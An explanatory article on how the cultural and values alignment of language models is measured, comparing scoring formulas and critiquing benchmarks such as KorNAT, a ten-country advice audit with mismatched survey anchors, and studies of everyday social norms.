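| Majority match (higher is better) | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
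| Expected agreement (higher is better) | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.415 |
| Total variation (lower is better) | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Wasserstein (lower is better) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Kullback–Leibler (lower is better) | infinite | infinite | 0 |
| Likert distance (closer to 0 is better) | −1.2 | +0.8 | 0 |

### Why the rankings differ

The model that always answers "stay" scores highest on majority match and expected agreement. Always giving the most common survey answer will maximise expected agreement on any question, because the score is a weighted average of the survey shares and an average can't exceed its largest value. The distance measures give a worse score to any model whose answers are less divided than the population's, so the model that reproduces the survey split scores best on them.

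The Likert distance also reverses the order of the two one-sided models. Going and sending money is the middle option, so it is closer to the respondents' average than staying is, even though fewer people chose it. A model could score a perfect 0 by recommending staying 70% of the time and leaving it to the siblings 30% of the time, without ever mentioning money. Averages suit scales whose middle option is a real compromise, and many family decisions have no such option.

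Each measure implies a view of what a good adviser does. Under majority match, a good adviser gives everyone the most popular recommendation. Expected agreement scores advice as if the user were drawn at random from the country, so the most popular answer again scores best. Wasserstein and Likert scores penalize near misses only slightly, which is sensible if the options lie along a line. A high correlation requires only that advice change from country to country in the same direction as opinion.

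Total variation and Kullback–Leibler divergence are used to test how closely a model's advice matches the distribution of survey answers. An adviser that matched it would behave oddly. Out of 100 eldest children in identical circumstances, it would tell 15, chosen at random, to leave their parents to the siblings. Matching the distribution makes sense for a model that stands in for survey respondents, because respondents disagree. A real adviser's recommendations would vary with the user's circumstances, but a test that sends the same prompt on every run can't detect that variation. It measures only randomness in the model's replies.

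### Getting a distribution out of a model

A model that always picks the majority answer can score worse than one that uses no information about people's views and weights every option equally. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared models with human answers to questions on politics, global issues and books people might read. Placing all the weight on the most popular answer gave an average total variation of 0.71, while spreading it evenly over the options gave 0.36. The invented survey shows the same pattern, with 0.45 for "always stay" and 0.22 for an even spread.

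The score also depends on how the tester obtains the model's shares. Meister and colleagues tried three methods: reading the probability the model assigned to each answer letter, having it write a sequence of 30 simulated answers, and asking it to state the percentages. GPT-4's distance was 0.55 with the first method, 0.28 with the second and 0.23 with the third, so it described a group's opinions more accurately than it imitated them.

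Small samples add random error, so even a perfect imitator would have scored about 0.12 on that benchmark with only 30 answers per question. A model whose true shares were exactly 55/30/15 would score roughly 0.10 after 30 runs and 0.02 after 1,000. Testers who collect only a few replies should compare their scores with what a perfect imitator would get at the same sample size, instead of with zero.

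Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, also found that the score depended on the method, using newer models and three surveys. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, five models averaged about 80 when they stated percentages and 64 when the researchers sampled their answers. The researchers then fitted a statistical correction that adjusted the models' percentages towards real survey data. It improved the match in almost 95% of the settings they tried, and one to ten example distributions were enough to fit it. The correction is useful for forecasting surveys, but it changes only the numbers after the model has answered, so a user would receive the same advice as before.

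### KorNAT, the first national benchmark

KorNAT, a South Korean test that Lee and colleagues published in 2024, has 4,000 questions on social values and 6,000 on general knowledge. The models it tested are long out of date, but it still shows better than most later work how the choice of formula can decide the result.

To find topics for the values questions, the team collected 1,644 keywords from reports on social conflict and from a year of news ending in July 2023. GPT-3.5-Turbo drafted questions from the keywords and related news articles, 34 workers revised the drafts, and seven of the most diligent checked them again. The team then surveyed 6,174 Korean adults, who answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each question received 219 responses on average. The team used trick questions and reworded repeats to exclude careless respondents, then weighted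 the responses by age, gender, education, region and income to bring the sample closer to the population. The weighting had little effect on the basic alignment score, changing it by at most 0.004 for any model.

That basic score, Social Value Alignment, is the share of respondents who chose the same option as the model, which is the same measure as expected agreement. If a model answers "agree" and 40% of Koreans did too, it scores 0.40. Because Koreans disagree with each other, the highest possible average was only 0.450. A model that always answered "neutral" would score 0.190.

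The aggregated version merges "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree", which raises the maximum score to 0.626. The neutral-processed version keeps all five options but makes "neutral" the only correct answer when neither side has more than half the respondents. Always answering "neutral" scores 0.388 on this version.

| Model | Basic | Aggregated | Neutral-processed |
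|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2 | 0.331 | 0.532 | 0.302 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.303 | 0.513 | 0.312 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.290 | 0.435 | 0.315 |
| Claude-1 | 0.286 | 0.407 | 0.321 |
| GPT-4 | 0.260 | 0.448 | 0.300 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.414 |
| Llama-2 | 0.252 | 0.315 | 0.370 |

PaLM-2 came first on two versions and next to last on the third. HyperCLOVA X, a model from the Korean company Naver trained heavily on Korean text, went from next to last to first, and was the only model to beat always answering neutrally on the neutral-processed score. It tended to avoid taking sides, so its rank depended on whether the formula penalized or rewarded doing so.

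The neutral rule also has a sharp cutoff. If 51% of respondents agree with a statement, the ordinary survey shares remain the key, but if 49% agree and fewer disagree, the key becomes "neutral" alone. The survey's margin of error was about 5.5 points, so many questions near the cutoff could have received either key.

GPT-4 declined to answer about 14% of the values questions and Claude-1 about 12%, and Lee and colleagues left those questions out of the scores. When a model's answer didn't use the wording of any option, GPT-4, itself one of the models being tested, matched the answer to an option.

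Lee and colleagues checked the scores against people's preferences. They showed Koreans PaLM-2's and Llama-2's answers to 100 questions, with reasons, and asked which answer was closer to their own opinion. Most respondents preferred PaLM-2's answer on 94 questions. This supports the basic and aggregated scores but counts against the neutral-processed score, which ranks Llama-2 higher. However, the check rather favours expected agreement, because that measure calculates something close to what respondents were asked, namely which answer they share.

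### How far conclusions change with the measure

In February 2026, Libovický tested this directly by giving four small open models (Llama 3, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5) 143 World Values Survey questions in English, German and Czech. Libovický compared their answers with those of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Czechia, Iran and China. In one condition the models gave only a number, and in the other they reasoned step by step first. The decoding method also varied between greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word, and sampling, which picks at random among the likely ones, as chatbots usually do.

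These settings alone could reverse a conclusion about whether a model resembles Americans. When Mistral reasoned first and Libovický sampled its answers, its mean squared difference from Americans was 0.022, about the distance between two Western countries. With greedy decoding, the difference rose to 0.188, well above the 0.069 between Germany and Iran, the two countries furthest apart in the study.

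Libovický also introduced the self-correlation distance, which is based on how answers go together. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. It computes the correlations between all pairs of questions, once across respondents and once across runs of the model, and measures how much the two sets of correlations differ. The table gives the distances from American respondents when the models reasoned before answering and Libovický sampled their answers. Lower distances are better.

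| Model | Mean squared difference | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.022 | 0.26 | 1.62 |
| Llama 3 | 0.059 | 1.47 | 1.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.062 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| EuroLLM | 0.125 | 0.97 | 1.74 |

Llama 3 is second on the first measure and last on the second. Mistral is first on both but third on self-correlation, where pairs of human populations differ by only 0.64 to 0.95. Mistral's average answers were close to Americans', but its opinions were far too consistent with one another. A model could fail the same way on everyday advice. The right share of its replies might tell people to stay near their parents, and the right share might tell them to lend a brother money, but in combinations that few real people would endorse.

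Stable estimates took about 100 samples for the mean squared difference and several hundred for Kullback–Leibler divergence, but most earlier studies had used one to ten. The four models are small and old by current standards, so these figures may not apply to today's assistants. The measures would probably still disagree, because their disagreement comes largely from the formulas.

### Sensitivity to wording and option order

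Changes to the answer format that no human adviser would notice can also shift a score. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 survey questions and either reversed the answer scale or had the models reply with a number instead of the full text. The resulting shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between the 15 countries in their data.

Chetvergov and colleagues found that option order had a smaller effect, but in all 18 model configurations with enough usable data, an option's position significantly affected how often the model chose it. Some configurations favoured the first option and others the second, by up to 16 percentage points. The usual remedy is to present every pair in both orders. For the same cost, swapping the order may work better than repeating the same prompt. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment on LLM judges in which swapping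 raised GPT-4's agreement with humans to 62.5%, compared with 60.9% for repetition.

Model rankings are more stable than absolute scores. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models scenarios with two defensible choices and varied the topic and the role the model played. For 11 of the models, they also varied the language and the sampling temperature, a setting that controls randomness. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models kept broadly the same order. A stable order helps show which of two models is more traditional. It is less useful for a survey benchmark, which scores each model by its distance from a fixed population, because moving every model by 20 points can change which one is closest to the 55% who said to stay.

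Results seem to vary less between versions of a prompt when the prompt describes a concrete dilemma than when it comes from a questionnaire. Huang and colleagues wrote five versions of each prompt and measured how much the results varied relative to their average. The variation was 9.3% for a standard values questionnaire and 2.5% for dilemmas drawn from Reddit. A tester who describes the eldest child's situation in full may therefore get more consistent results than one who asks whether children have a duty to their parents.

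### Do closed answers predict open-ended advice?

Steady closed answers may not be enough, because there is only weak evidence that they show what a model tells users. Chetvergov and colleagues had models respond to the same 5,144 situations by rating possible responses one at a time, choosing between pairs of them, and writing their own. For each of these three formats, the researchers ranked the ten basic values by how strongly the model favoured them. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free text, and 0.43 between ratings and free text. Between a general values questionnaire and free text, it was only 0.04. The free-text rankings depend on an automatic scorer, so coding errors may explain some of the mismatch.

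Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, avoided that problem by not coding free text. They took 104 real queries, some from chatbot users and some from advice columns and forums, each with five prepared replies that earlier research had linked to particular values. They then calculated how likely each of eight open models was to produce each reply. The value rankings from this method correlated at only about 0.3 with those from questionnaires, while two versions of the questionnaire correlated at 0.74 with each other. Human participants' questionnaire answers did predict which of the prepared replies they identified with, so a flaw in the replies doesn't explain the low correlation. An eldest child's message about a job offer doesn't make it obvious which value is being tested, but Song and colleagues suggest that questionnaire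 items do, and that models respond with what sounds socially desirable.

The evidence is mixed. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Moore and colleagues that found models relatively consistent across multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Models may be more consistent when both formats ask for an opinion on a stated topic than when one asks for help with a problem. For everyday advice, a tester can find out how consistent a given model is by collecting its multiple-choice and open-ended answers to the same dilemmas and reporting how often they agree.

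## Can a general values survey serve as the answer key?

Jeripity Venkata's April 2026 audit is a good case study of taking a test's answer key from a general values survey. Its appendices include the prompts, the average ratings and the whole key, so a reader can check the key against the survey.

### How the audit worked

The audit covered Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Besides the eldest child's dilemma, it included nine others, in which users ask about leaving a degree their parents chose, keeping a job after marriage, challenging a manager, accepting an arranged marriage, ending an unhappy marriage, seeing a therapist against the family's wishes, missing a religious event for work, questioning a doctor, and reporting a relative to the authorities.

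There were four prompt conditions. American users wrote in English and didn't mention their country. Each of the other nine countries had three conditions: the local language alone, the local language with the sentence "I am from [country]", and English with that sentence. With ten dilemmas and three models, this makes 840 replies.

The two LLM judges, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated replies on a five-point scale from collectivist to individualist, with 3 meaning balanced. Their ratings correlated at 0.575, so one judge's ratings account for only about a third of the variation in the other's. The judges' prompt included the reply and the user's country but not the dilemma.

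The gap is the advice's rating minus the country's rescaled survey average (the anchor). Jeripity Venkata reports an average gap of +0.76, meaning the advice was, on average, more individualist than the anchors. The gap was +1.85 for Nigeria, +0.82 for India and −0.43 for Japan, the only country with a negative gap.

Readers can reproduce these figures from the appendices. The next table shows each country's ratings, averaged over its prompt conditions, and its anchors, averaged over the ten dilemmas.

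| Country | Average rating of advice | Average anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.20 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.15 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.71 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.53 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

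The abstract lists Nigeria and India as the countries with the largest gaps, but by these figures Russia, China and Brazil all have larger gaps than India. The anchors vary much more than the advice, with average anchors ranging from 2.05 to 4.11 and average advice ratings from 3.04 to 4.23. Nigeria and Japan received fairly similar advice, and their gaps differ by more than two points mainly because their anchors are so different. The headline results therefore depend heavily on whether the anchors are right.

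### What the anchor questions asked

Most of the anchor items are wrong. The audit identifies each one by its code in Wave 7 of the World Values Survey, and the survey's master questionnaire gives the wording for each code.

| Code | Label in the audit | What the survey asked | Dilemmas it was used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q6 | Religion | How important religion is in your life | Therapist, religious event |
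| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women | Eldest child, reporting a relative |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad | Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage |
| Q71 | Authority | How much confidence you have in the government | Parents' choice of degree, manager, doctor |
| Q75 | Gender | How much confidence you have in universities | Job after marriage |

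Only Q6 is labeled correctly, so eight of the ten dilemmas have an anchor from a survey question on a different subject. The anchor for advice to the eldest child came from a question about male and female executives, and the anchor for advice to a wife whose husband wants her to give up her career came from a question about universities.

The codes in the table could have been misprints, with the right data behind them. The survey's published counts rule this out for Q45. Scoring "good thing" as 1, "don't mind" as 2 and "bad thing" as 3, and leaving out people who gave no answer, the average is 1.100 in the World Values Survey's Nigerian data and 2.794 in the Japanese data. The audit gives these countries anchors of 1.00 and 5.00. If the other countries were placed between them in proportion, a country with an average of x would get

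anchor = 1 + 4 × (x − 1.100) / (2.794 − 1.100)

The Russian average of 1.559 gives 2.08, and the Brazilian average of 1.325 gives 1.53. Both match the audit's "divorce" anchors to two decimal places, as do the results for China (2.11) and South Korea (3.67). Four such matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the numbers labelled "divorce" are almost certainly answers about respect for authority.

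The survey's actual divorce question is Q185, which asks how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10. In the American data, 3.8% of respondents said it was never justifiable, compared with 39% in China, but the audit's "divorce" anchors are nearly identical, at 2.10 and 2.11. In the German data, 40% said divorce was always justifiable, but Germany's anchor is 2.35, on the collectivist side of the scale. The audit would therefore probably have counted a reply encouraging an unhappy German spouse to think about leaving as out of step with German opinion.

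The data available for the other items also fit the questionnaire's wording. Mexico has the highest possible "authority" anchor, 5.00, and 54.1% of respondents in the Mexican data had no confidence at all in the government. The American anchor is lower, at 4.10, and 30.5% of respondents in the American data had no confidence at all. Germany has the highest "obedience" anchor, and 88% of respondents in the German data disagreed that men make better executives. China's "gender" anchor is low, at 1.59, and 91% of respondents in the Chinese data had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in universities.

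China's "authority" anchor is 1.00, the lowest possible. In the survey's 2018 data, about 95% of Chinese respondents said they trusted the national government. Hickel, in *Support for government in China*, asks whether they answered honestly. Studies that let respondents hide their individual answers have put the figure at 62% to 66%. Even if the survey result is accurate, trust in a government is very weak evidence about whether a student should leave a degree that their parents chose.

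Using the wrong survey items may also explain the audit's findings about particular topics. Jeripity Venkata reports that the individualist bias was strongest in the dilemmas about marriage and gender roles. But averaged over the ten countries, the anchors for these dilemmas are 2.41 and 2.48, while the others range from 3.27 to 3.42. Identical advice would therefore produce a gap 0.8 to 1.0 points larger on these dilemmas than on the others. The audit also found that models were unusually deferential towards managers, but it measured this against survey respondents' confidence in the government.

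Jeripity Venkata checked the choice of items by having GPT-4o independently match the ten dilemmas to survey variables. Its choices agreed with the audit's at a kappa of 0.62. The three disagreements were about topics, such as whether obedience or attitudes to divorce better suited the arranged marriage dilemma. Agreement on a topic couldn't reveal that a variable code belonged to a different question.

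India's anchors have two more problems. First, the paper's worked example uses 2.08 for India, but the table of anchors has 1.00 for the same item. The headline gap of +0.82 matches the table, and changing this one anchor to 2.08 would lower the gap to about +0.71. Second, the source of the Indian data is unclear. The audit cites version 5.0 of the Wave 7 data, released in 2022, but the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* dates India's fieldwork to 2023 and its addition to the Wave 7 data to April 2024.

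### Would the right questions have been enough?

The questionnaire has better matches for several dilemmas. Q38 asks whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, which is close to the eldest child's problem. Q17 records whether people consider obedience an especially important quality for children to learn, and Q32 asks whether being a housewife is as fulfilling as working for pay. If Q185 is used for the unhappy marriage, about half of the dilemmas would have a reasonable match.

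Even when a survey question closely matches the dilemma, a person's answer doesn't determine what advice they would give. Someone who strongly agrees with Q38 could tell the eldest child to stay, or to take the job and pay for a carer. Someone who disagrees could still advise staying because these particular parents are struggling.

For other dilemmas, no survey item is likely to settle the question. The user who wants to see a therapist has had severe anxiety for almost a year, and a doctor has recommended therapy. The audit used the importance of religion as the standard, and here the label is correct. But a devout person may see no conflict between faith and therapy. Nigeria's anchor on this item is 1.09, so a model that tells a Nigerian user to follow the doctor's recommendation could show one of the largest gaps in the study for advice that many religious Nigerians would presumably give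 too.

### Relative anchors and absolute ratings

According to a note in the paper, anchors of exactly 1.00 or 5.00 are country averages that reached the end of the survey's answer scale. An average can reach the end of the scale only if every respondent gives the same extreme answer. In Nigeria, 90.6% of respondents called greater respect for authority a good thing, which is unusually high agreement but not unanimity. In Mexico, 17% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the government.

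As the calculation for Q45 shows, the country with the lowest average gets an anchor of 1, the country with the highest gets 5, and the rest fall in between. The next table compares some of the audit's anchors with the values they would have if 1 and 5 stood for the ends of the answer scale. It includes figures from the American data on executives.

| Question and country | Average answer | Audit's anchor | Anchor with fixed ends |
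|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for authority, Nigeria | 1.10 out of 3 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Respect for authority, Japan | 2.79 out of 3 | 5.00 | 4.59 |
| Confidence in government, Mexico | 3.32 out of 4 | 5.00 | 4.10 |
| Confidence in government, United States | 2.92 out of 4 | 4.10 | 3.56 |
| Male executives, Germany | 3.37 out of 4 | 5.00 | 4.16 |
| Male executives, United States | 3.24 out of 4 | 4.65 | 3.99 |

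An anchor of 3 means that a country's average is halfway between the lowest and highest in the comparison, while a judge's rating of 3 means that a reply is balanced. Both scales run from 1 to 5, but subtracting one number from the other has no clear meaning because they measure different things.

The invented survey shows how this can create a gap where none exists. Suppose that in each of the three countries from the previous section, a model recommends staying exactly as often as the respondents do. A judge gives 1 to a reply that recommends staying and 5 to one that recommends leaving. The anchors are relative, as in the audit.

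| Country | Say "stay" | Model recommends "stay" | Average rating | Relative anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 55% | 2.8 | 1.0 | +1.8 |
| B | 40% | 40% | 3.4 | 3.0 | +0.4 |
| C | 25% | 25% | 4.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 |

The model matches every population perfectly, but it appears far too individualist in the most collectivist country and too collectivist in the most individualist one. The audit reported the same pattern for Nigeria and Japan. Some of the real gaps may still come from the models' advice, but the method would tend to produce this pattern even if the advice matched perfectly.

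Relative anchors also depend on which countries are in the study. If Nigeria were left out, Brazil would have the lowest average on respect for authority, and Russia's anchor would fall from 2.08 to 1.64. The gap for Russian users would grow by 0.44 points on both marriage dilemmas, even though the Russian respondents and the advice were the same.

Japan's anchor is 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas. Ratings can't go above 5, so the gap there can only be zero or negative. Jeripity Venkata tested the Japanese result by leaving out the three dilemmas about marriage and gender, and the gap moved from −0.43 to −0.48, so those dilemmas didn't cause the reversal. But two of the seven remaining dilemmas use the religion item, where Japan is also at 5.00, and three use confidence in the government. The conclusion that models hold an outdated stereotype of Japan as group-oriented may be true, but this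 comparison can't establish it.

The audit's significance tests take the anchors as given, so they could not reveal that an anchor came from the wrong question. A simple test of whether the average gap differs from zero gave a t-statistic of 15.65. Replies to the same dilemma or for the same country tend to resemble each other, so Jeripity Venkata also fitted models that allow for this grouping. The average gap for Claude was still significant, with z-statistics between 3.86 and 6.81. The paper calls the simple test conservative, although ignoring such grouping usually makes a result look more certain than it is.

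One analysis compared ranks, which avoids the problem of scale but not the problem of the wrong survey items. It tested whether countries with more individualist anchors also received more individualist advice. The rank correlations for the three models were between 0.37 and 0.42, and with only ten countries, none was statistically significant.

### What remains without the anchors

The judges' ratings don't depend on the survey, so comparisons between prompts are still informative. The next table gives the average ratings for the three prompt conditions used outside the United States. The American average, for prompts in English that named no country, was 4.23.

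| Users' country | Local language | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Nigeria | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
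| Average | 3.94 | 3.74 | 3.71 |

The models adapted their advice when users named their country, though how much varied by country. The comparison is cleanest for Nigeria because all its prompts were in English. When the prompts named no country, the Nigerian and American versions were identical, and their ratings were nearly the same, at 4.17 and 4.23. This suggests that telling the judges the user's country had little effect on their ratings, at least in this case. Adding "I am from Nigeria" to the prompts lowered the average rating by 0.4 points, and a second run gave almost exactly the same result.

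That comparison also changes the meaning of Nigeria's headline gap. A third of the replies used to calculate it went to users who had given no sign of being Nigerian.

Once a user had named a country, the choice between English and the local language made little difference on average. The paper reports that Claude became more collectivist in the user's language and Gemini more individualist. But when the appendix compares local-language prompts with the American baseline, which had only ten replies per model, all three models moved in the collectivist direction. Gemini shifted by 0.75 standard deviations, Claude by 0.39 and GPT-5.4 by 0.32, and only Gemini's shift was clearly different from zero.

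The models' advice was mostly individualist by the judges' standard. Only one average in the table, for Indian users writing in their own language and naming their country, is below the balanced point of 3. Some of this tilt may come from the dilemmas, which are told from the side of the person who wants to break away. One user hates the degree "deeply", and another writes "I genuinely need help". A sensible adviser from almost anywhere might support these users, and the judges could rate that support as individualist.

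DeepSeek also scored autonomy, deference to authority and family orientation. Autonomy averaged about 4.6, the strongest result in the study. Family orientation averaged 2.77, which the paper calls collectivist in one sentence and a sign of downplaying family duty in the next. The judge's instructions used the same key, from collectivist to individualist, for all four scores, so a low family score could mean either that the advice was collectivist or that it downplayed family duty.

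Jeripity Venkata also acknowledges that ten dilemmas are few, that the judges may share the bias of the models they rated, and that Google Translate produced the prompts in other languages. The replies, ratings and code are public, so other researchers could recalculate the gaps with better items and a common scale. The direction of the overall result might well stay the same, since most of the ratings are high, but the sizes of the gaps and the order of the countries would probably change.

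### Checks before reusing a general survey

Most of these errors would have been easy to catch. A tester who wants to use a general survey as an answer key can check the following.

1. **The wording.** Print each survey question in full beside the dilemma it is meant to grade. A reader who sees the eldest child next to a question about business executives will notice the mistake at once.
2. **The numbers.** Recalculate a few country averages from the published counts, and record the version of the data and the year of the fieldwork. Answers can change quickly. In China, the share who thought greater respect for authority would be a good thing rose from 41% in 2013 to 61% in 2018.
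3. **The link to the advice.** Ask a small sample in each country both the survey question and the dilemma. If people who agree that children must care for their parents are no more likely to tell the eldest child to stay, the item can't grade the advice.
4. **The scale.** Run the scoring on an imaginary model that copies the population exactly. It should get a gap of zero in every country.
5. **The choice of countries and items.** Repeat the analysis without one country, then with another plausible item. A finding that disappears either time is too fragile to report as a fact about a model.
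6. **Comparability.** Comparing gaps between countries also requires measurement invariance, meaning that the question measures the same thing on the same scale in each of them.

The third check requires new fieldwork, so borrowing an existing survey saves much less. If researchers are already asking people in each country about the dilemma, they could enlarge the sample and use those answers as the answer key.

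## How well do models match surveyed norms of everyday conduct?

In September 2026, Eriksson and colleagues had models predict how people answered the survey question in the Global Study of Everyday Norms. This avoids the mismatched questions of the ten-country audit. The test measures what models know about norms, not the advice they give, but an assistant that doesn't know what people in a country find rude can't reliably warn anyone about it.

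### The survey and the task

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey. Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours are in ten situations, which gives 150 scenarios. The behaviours include arguing, crying, kissing, flirting, eating and reading a newspaper, and the situations include a funeral, a job interview, a bus and a party. Each participant rated a random selection of scenarios on a six-point scale, coded from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The average for one scenario in one society is typically based on 54 ratings. Most participants were students, so the averages aren't national estimates.

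Eriksson and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model to imagine a number of people from a named society rating a scenario, and to estimate their average rating. They repeated this five times for every society and scenario and averaged the replies. They explored the GPT-5 results first, then publicly registered two of the findings as predictions before testing the other three models, and both predictions held for all three.

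### The size of the differences and their pattern

A model can misjudge how much societies differ or which ones are more accepting, and it can make either error without the other. In the three invented countries from the section on scoring, 55%, 40% and 25% of people say that the eldest child should stay. A model that estimates 45%, 40% and 35% ranks the countries correctly, with a correlation of 1, but its differences are a third of the true size. A model that estimates 25%, 40% and 55% gets the size of the differences right but reverses the order.

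Eriksson and colleagues compared the size of the variation across societies by dividing the standard deviation of the model's estimates by that of the survey averages for each scenario. A ratio of 1 means that the estimates vary as much across societies as the survey averages do. They compared the pattern of variation by correlating the estimates with the survey averages across societies, again for each scenario. The table gives the averages over all 150 scenarios. The last column instead gives the correlation across scenarios within one society.

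| Model | Size ratio | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

All four models predicted differences between societies that were less than half as large as those in the survey. They also predicted poorly which societies were more accepting, with correlations below 0.30 for 49% to 66% of scenarios, depending on the model. Random error in the survey explains little of this. A perfect predictor would have reached a correlation of about 0.90, and correcting for random error in both the survey and the models' answers raises the models' correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40. Correcting the survey's spread for sampling noise raises the ratio of predicted to surveyed differences to between 0.47 and 0.54.

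Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues found that societies largely agree on which scenarios are more appropriate than others, which explains the seemingly contradictory high figures in the last column. Arguing at a funeral, for example, is presumably considered worse than talking at a party almost everywhere. A model could therefore ignore the country's name, give the same ranking for all 90 societies and still do well within each. A benchmark that reported only this within-society correlation would make such a model look culturally knowledgeable.

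Within a society, the models spread their ratings of the scenarios 33% to 58% more widely than respondents did, so caution with numbers alone doesn't explain why they understated the differences between societies. They were also too strict on average, by 0.19 to 0.64 points. Two other prompts, one asking directly how appropriate the behaviour is and one using a scale from 0 to 100, produced size ratios of at most 0.55.

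Most of the models also had trouble estimating changes over time. A survey about twenty years earlier covered 120 of the scenarios in 26 of the societies, so Eriksson and colleagues had the models estimate ratings for that time too. The models got the direction of change right for 46% to 65% of scenarios. Guessing that everything had become more acceptable would have been right for 56%, and only Gemini did better than that.

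### Kissing, flirting and reading the newspaper

The average correlations combine values that varied widely by behaviour. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for swearing. It was 0.12 for bargaining, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order of behaviours from highest to lowest correlation was much the same for the other models.

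Models were better at identifying which societies disapproved more of a behaviour when it was one that people call vulgar, such as kissing, flirting or swearing. The survey asked some participants what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would see as its main problem, and the models' accuracy rose with the share who chose vulgarity over options such as lack of consideration or lack of sense. Societies differ more over kissing, but that doesn't fully explain the pattern, because the correlation between vulgarity and accuracy was still between 0.48 and 0.54 after adjusting for how much the survey averages varied.

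Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgarity, so more of this information reaches the training data. The explanation is tentative because it rests on only 15 behaviours. If it's right, an assistant may give a traveller fairly good information about kissing in public and poor information about bargaining in a restaurant, which guidebooks and films discuss less.

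### Are models more accurate about richer countries?

At first sight, models match the norms of more developed societies better. Eriksson and colleagues compared each model's errors with the United Nations' Human Development Index, a measure of income, education and life expectancy, in the 85 societies that have a score. After they removed each model's general strictness towards a society, the remaining error was smaller in more developed societies, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.77.

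Most of the link between a society's development and how well models match its norms disappears after adjusting for two features of the survey results. More developed societies tended to have norms closer to the world average, which makes them easier to guess. Their ratings also varied more between scenarios, and since the models exaggerate those differences everywhere, they fit such societies better. After this adjustment, development had a small effect for GPT-5 and Gemini and no clear effect for the other two models. The effects of development and the spread of ratings are hard to separate, because the two are closely correlated (0.71).

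A regional comparison also counts against the idea that models reproduce Western norms best. Eriksson and colleagues measured how far each model reproduced a society's departures from the world average, where 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. The models scored 0.18 to 0.29 for Western societies and 0.26 to 0.44 for Asian ones. Models may therefore make smaller errors in the West without better capturing what sets Western societies apart. UMass (2026) reported that GPT-4o estimated the moral concerns of Western nations more accurately than those of others, and the same two checks would be worth applying to that result.

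### Why the results for the United States look so much better

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) reports far better results for models, using data from one country. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 scenarios, from a set of 555, on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers measured how far each person's ratings were from the group's averages, and how far models' estimates of those averages were from the actual values.

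GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points on average, less than any of the 555 participants. GPT-5 was more accurate than 99.1% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro than 99.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 98.0%. The models tended to make the same errors. Three of the four rated reading in church as much less appropriate than Americans did, perhaps because their ratings reflected reading a novel, while Americans were thinking of a hymn book.

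The comparison favours the models, because they predicted an average while the participants gave their own ratings. A participant who disagreed with most Americans counted as inaccurate, even if they knew what most Americans think. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison on the grounds that a rating of appropriateness is partly a report of what others accept. A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), removed most of the problem by asking 320 people to estimate the average. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. Averaging several models' estimates improved accuracy only a little, because the models made similar errors. Averaging people's estimates improved it a great deal, and combining people's estimates with models' estimates worked best.

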